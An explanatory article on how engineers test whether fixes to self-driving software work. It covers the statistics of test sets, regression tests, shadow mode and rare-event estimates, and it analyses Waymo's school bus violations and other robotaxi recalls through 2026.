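| Test set | Example | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of object, new places and dates | Box trailers in a city absent from training | The network learned the training sites |
| Related kinds of object | Side-on tankers and flatbeds | The fix covers only box trailers |
| Harmless lookalikes | Overpasses, pale walls, billboards | The network now raises more false alarms |
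| Ordinary driving | Random frames from many cities | Retraining caused forgetting |

Test scores also become less reliable when engineers reuse a test set to choose between versions. If they compare ten versions on the same 100 trailers and keep the best, they partly select for luck. If each version would find 75% of trailers in the long run and their errors were unrelated, the top score could be about 82%. To avoid this bias, engineers can set aside a separate test set and use it only once, after they have chosen a version.

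### Regression tests

A regression test checks that the new version still passes the tests the old one passed. For each failure it fixes, a company should add a test to the collection it runs before every release.

A better average can hide new failures. Suppose the old version passes 900 of 1,000 recorded scenes and the new one passes 910. The new version may pass 30 scenes that the old one failed, and fail 20 that the old one passed. Some of these changes are noise, since two networks trained on identical data from different random starting weights also disagree. If two such copies of the old version differ on 40 scenes, a difference of 50 between the old and new versions is unremarkable. Engineers should still look at each of the 20 new failures, because any of them could be a missed pedestrian.

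Many faults lie outside the network, so some tests have to run the complete driving software in simulation. The condition for passing matters as much as the scene. If a test ends when the car stops for a school bus, the software will pass even if it would drive on three seconds later. The test has to continue until the bus switches off its lights and folds in its stop arm, the sign that swings out from its side.

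### How many examples a test needs

Suppose the old network found 60 of 100 trailers and the new one finds 75 of a different 100. A 95% interval for the difference between two such rates is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two recall figures and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of examples. The square root comes to 0.065, so the improvement is 15 points, give or take 12.8. The new network is probably better, but the true gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. With 1,000 trailers in each set, the interval would shrink to between 11 and 19.

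Running both networks on the same trailers gives a more precise answer, because neither is tested on a harder set than the other. If the new network finds 20 trailers that the old one missed and misses 5 that the old one found, the interval for the improvement runs from about 6 to 24 points.

These calculations assume independent examples. If the 100 images show only ten trucks, ten times each, they contain less information. A common approximation for the effective number of examples is

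n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of images per truck and ρ measures how alike the results for one truck are, from 0 to 1. With ρ at 0.5, the 100 images are worth about 18 independent ones. Two separate sets of that kind would give an interval from −15 to 45 points, which doesn't even establish that the new network is better.

A perfect result also leaves some doubt. By the same calculation as for the painted wall, 300 independent trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.99%, at 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of trials without a failure. A fleet that met 500 stopped school buses a week could therefore pass all 300 test encounters and still drive past about five buses a week. Lowering the limit to one failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

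### Running the new version silently

Before a new version controls any car, a company can run it in shadow mode alongside the old version, as Tesla did, and record where the two disagree.

People then need to label only the frames where the two versions disagree. Suppose the versions differ on 2,000 of ten million frames, and checkers find that the new one was right on 1,500 and the old one on 500. The new version is then right on 1,000 more frames overall, because both versions gave the same output on all the others. Both may have been wrong on some of those other frames, so this method doesn't measure how many objects the new version still misses.

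Shadow mode is better at revealing new false alarms than at confirming that a rare failure has been fixed. If side-on trailers appear in one frame per million, ten million frames will include only about ten that show one. The season also matters, since a shadow-mode run in July will record very few school buses.

The new version's decisions also have no effect on what happens next. If it would have braked 80 metres before an obstacle but the old version kept going, every later frame shows a situation that the new version would have avoided. Engineers can start from the moment the two versions first disagree and simulate what would have happened with the new version in control.

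Companies often release new software to part of the fleet first. This catches common faults quickly, but rare ones can take months to appear. For example, a fault that would cause 1.5 violations a week across the whole fleet would cause 0.15 a week on a tenth of it. Engineers would have to wait 20 weeks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Whether repairs lower the overall risk

A fix can pass every test and still hardly improve safety. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, argued this in 2018 when discussing what he calls the "heavy tail" of rare surprises. Developers drive until something goes wrong, fix it and drive on. If a few types of surprise cause most of the trouble, this soon reduces the risk. But if most surprises are of types nobody has met before, each fix prevents something that would probably never have happened again. Koopman concluded that a car also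 needs to detect when something is unfamiliar and stay safe anyway.

Engineers can estimate how heavy the tail is from their own records. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next surprise will be of a new type:

P(new) ≈ n₁ / N

N is the number of surprises so far, and n₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. If 1,000 surprises include 200 one-off types, about 20% of the next surprises will be of new types. This is because if you remove one surprise from the list, its type will be missing from the other 999 only if it occurred once, which is true of 200 of the 1,000.

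At 20%, fixing known types is clearly worthwhile, because repairing all of them perfectly would prevent about 80% of future surprises. If 900 of the 1,000 were one-offs, the same repairs would prevent only 10%. A company can therefore use the estimate to put a number on Koopman's argument.

The share of new types may fall slowly. If the frequency of the i-th most common type is proportional to i^(−β), as in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's model, the share of new types after N surprises falls roughly in proportion to

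N^(−(β − 1)/β)

When β is 1.25, halving the share requires recording 32 times as many surprises. A company that had recorded 1,000 would need about 32,000 to cut the share from 20% to 10%. If β were 2, it would need only 4,000.

The estimate also depends on how engineers define a type. Counting overturned trucks of each colour separately produces many more one-offs than counting all overturned trucks together. The sensible definition groups cases that the same repair would fix. Critics of the heavy-tail argument can reasonably reply that one repair may also help with cases the network has never encountered. For example, training on overturned box trucks may help it detect overturned tankers.

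The share of surprises that remains after repair is

u(1 − g) + (1 − u)(1 − s)

where u is the share that are of new types, g is the share of those that the network handles anyway, and s is the success rate of repairs on known types. With u at 20% and s at 95%, the remaining share is 24% if nothing generalises and 14% if the network handles half of the new types. With u at 90%, it drops from about 91% to 46%. Generalisation therefore matters most when the tail is heaviest.

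One way to measure g is to test a trailer repair on tankers and flatbeds. Some evidence already suggests that g can be well above zero. Web pretraining more than doubled *FOMO-3D*'s score on rare classes, without a separate repair for each class. But Feldman and Zhang found that memorised single examples mainly helped with objects that looked much like them.

Robotaxi safety figures also support the critics. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In late 2025 the company said its cars had injury crashes involving pedestrians at a twelfth of the human rate. A car can evidently become much safer than a human driver even if its developers haven't foreseen every situation.

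But we can learn little from these averages about how heavy the tail is. Much of a robotaxi's advantage comes from never being drunk, tired or distracted on ordinary streets. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance and robotaxis have five. If four of those five come from situations nobody foresaw, the robotaxis are far safer than people, but the heavy-tail argument still applies to their remaining crashes.

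Evidence about deaths accumulates slowly. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show a lower rate at 95% confidence, and its software would change many times along the way. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if a fault is new, safe miles driven with earlier software are poor evidence about the current version. A reader commented on the post that a car with some strange failures may still be worth having if it prevents many deaths overall. That is a reasonable case for keeping robotaxis on the road, but it doesn't help a company check whether it has fixed a particular fault.

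### Waymo and the school buses

In every US state, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the fault. Its cars had long included features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. This version could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would then move on to clear the road. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first case Waymo knows of occurred on September 22.

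By this account, the fault was in how the cars behaved. A car could correctly detect the bus, the lights and the stop arm and still drive on, so more pictures of school buses would not have fixed the problem. The fault was also a regression, because a change in one part of the software triggered a previously harmless rule in another. This supports Koopman's point about mileage, since the cars had driven their earlier miles without that combination. A simulated test that lasted until the bus folded in its arm could have caught the fault.

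NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, after a Waymo car passed a school bus in Atlanta. Waymo's engineers found the fault that month, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17.

*Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the Austin school district dated November 20, lists 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five of them happened after November 5, when Waymo had told the district that updates were in place. In one of those five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of these cars may not yet have had the new software, because installation took until November 17.

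The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee the cars would obey the law. Four days later, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether Waymo had paused service and whether it planned a recall. A safety recall, unlike a detector's recall, is a manufacturer's formal notice of a defect and its remedy. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo announced a recall in early December but declined to suspend service, saying the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

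The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the November update, so the announcement changed nothing in the cars. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but the district had counted 19 violations, so some may have had another cause.

Also in early December, Waymo brought two cars to a district parking lot for a four-hour session with seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions" (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said "another two or three violations" followed the session (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

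Recordings like these can help a network recognise flashing lights, but they don't address the cause that Waymo gave for the recall. Four hours in one parking lot is also a small test. If each approach took two minutes, the two cars could have made 240 approaches. Even if they stopped correctly every time, the true failure rate could still be 1.2%, and it could be higher on real streets, where traffic, hills and parked cars make the lights harder to see.

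By mid-January 2026 the district's count had reached 24. The five additional violations came in about five school weeks, allowing for holidays. At the earlier rate, seven or eight would have been expected. Even if the update had done nothing, there was about a one in four chance of seeing five or fewer, so it is impossible to tell from these counts whether the update brought the "material improvement" that Waymo reported.

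Human drivers pass school buses too. The district had issued more than 7,000 citations to all vehicles, of which Waymo's 24 made up 0.34%. Waymo's record is worse than average if its cars made up less than 0.34% of the traffic that met stopped buses. Koopman estimates very roughly that it was ten times worse than human drivers' record. Because all Waymo's cars run the same software, the 24 citations can be seen as repeat offenses by one driver. The district's police pointed out that about 98% of drivers who received one citation did not receive a second.

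### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The pass on January 12, 2026, had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin. It was daylight and clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out.

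The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five other passenger cars also passed the bus during the stop, four before the Waymo moved and one behind it. Nobody was hurt.

The worker's answer was a human error. Perception seems to have played a part too, because the car would have had less reason to send the question if it had identified the lights with high confidence. The wrong answer then led to a violation because the software drove on while the car's cameras could still have shown the stop arms.

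A car doesn't have to treat a remote worker's answer as final. Suppose its network gives a 70% probability that a school bus's signals are active, and that remote workers answer correctly 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a "No" lowers the probability to about 11%. If passing an active school bus is more than about eight times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should stay where it is and ask again. Better images of flashing lights would help if they raised the network's initial probability to 99%, because it would then still be 84% after a wrong "No".

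The NTSB has since added a March 25 pass to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. The causes of the other passes after November 2025 are not public.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the update.

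That shows the update did not end the problem, but the cars may still have improved. The period before the update was short. If there were 20 incidents in 12 school weeks before it and 30 in 30 weeks after, 60% would have come after the update even though the weekly rate fell from 1.7 to 1. NHTSA has kept the real totals confidential.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Austin has cameras on all its school buses, so a lack of citations is stronger evidence there than in a city that relies on witnesses. With no violations in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. If no violation went uncited, something Waymo did after the first update has worked much better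 than the update itself. It could have been new software, better remote assistance or a change in where the cars drive, and only the first would show that the driving software had improved.

### Other robotaxi recalls

Companies have recalled robotaxis over how they handled several other unusual situations. In most cases, the sensors or the network were only part of the problem.

| Recall | Cause given | Remedy | Did the fault return? |
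|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2024: towed pickup | Software wrongly predicted the pickup's path | Software update | No public report of it |
| Waymo, December 2025: school buses | Car gave clearing the road priority over waiting | Software update | Yes, though at least one later pass had a different cause |
| Waymo, May 2026: flooded roads | Car could detect a flooded lane and slow without stopping | At first, stricter weather limits and updated maps | Not known |
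| Waymo, June 2026: closed freeway lanes | Car missed construction zones or gave avoiding other hazards priority | Software update and better information about closures | Yes, at least 11 incidents from October 1 |
| Zoox, July 2026: smoke | Software might not detect heavy smoke | Update that adds smoke detection | No public report of it |

The 2024 recall came after two Waymo cars hit the same pickup in Phoenix, minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and Waymo's software predicted that the pickup would move in a different direction from the tow truck. The cars had detected the pickup, so the failure was in prediction, as it was with the school buses.

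The flood recall also involved a hazard that the car could detect. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how its cars on faster roads might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the cars' operating limits while it worked on the software, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

The closed-lane recall is the clearest case of a fault that returned. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars received and responded to closure information. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

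Waymo gives two causes, "failing to recognize the construction zone" and giving other hazards too much priority, but doesn't say how many events involved each. The June update addressed both and also made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Freeway service began to resume on June 25, and every driverless car had the update by June 29.

Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. Around the same time, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic in all lanes of a freeway. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*.

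In November, Waymo issued a second recall over closed lanes, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. For now, the remedy is to keep them off freeways. Waymo issued another recall the same day because its cars did not always stay stopped for police directing traffic by hand. It had corrected that software before filing.

The closed-lane incidents came in clusters, with five cars on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Cars with the same software are likely to misread the same closure in the same way, so engineers may learn little more from seven incidents at one site than from one. If the first car to enter a closed lane reports it, the company can block that stretch of road for the rest of the fleet within minutes, long before new software is ready.

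Zoox recalled 105 cars after a single event. On June 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi in Las Vegas drove into thick smoke that hid a fire scene with no cones around it. According to Quartz (2026), the car braked sharply and stopped, and a remote worker then backed it out. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) attributes the problem to software that may not detect heavy smoke. This makes it mainly a perception fault, like those in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla in poor visibility. The recall's software update adds smoke detection, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*.

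The recalled software had been on the road for about 12 weeks and had one such event. If that was the true rate, an unfixed fleet would have had about a one in five chance of going from mid-July to early December without another.
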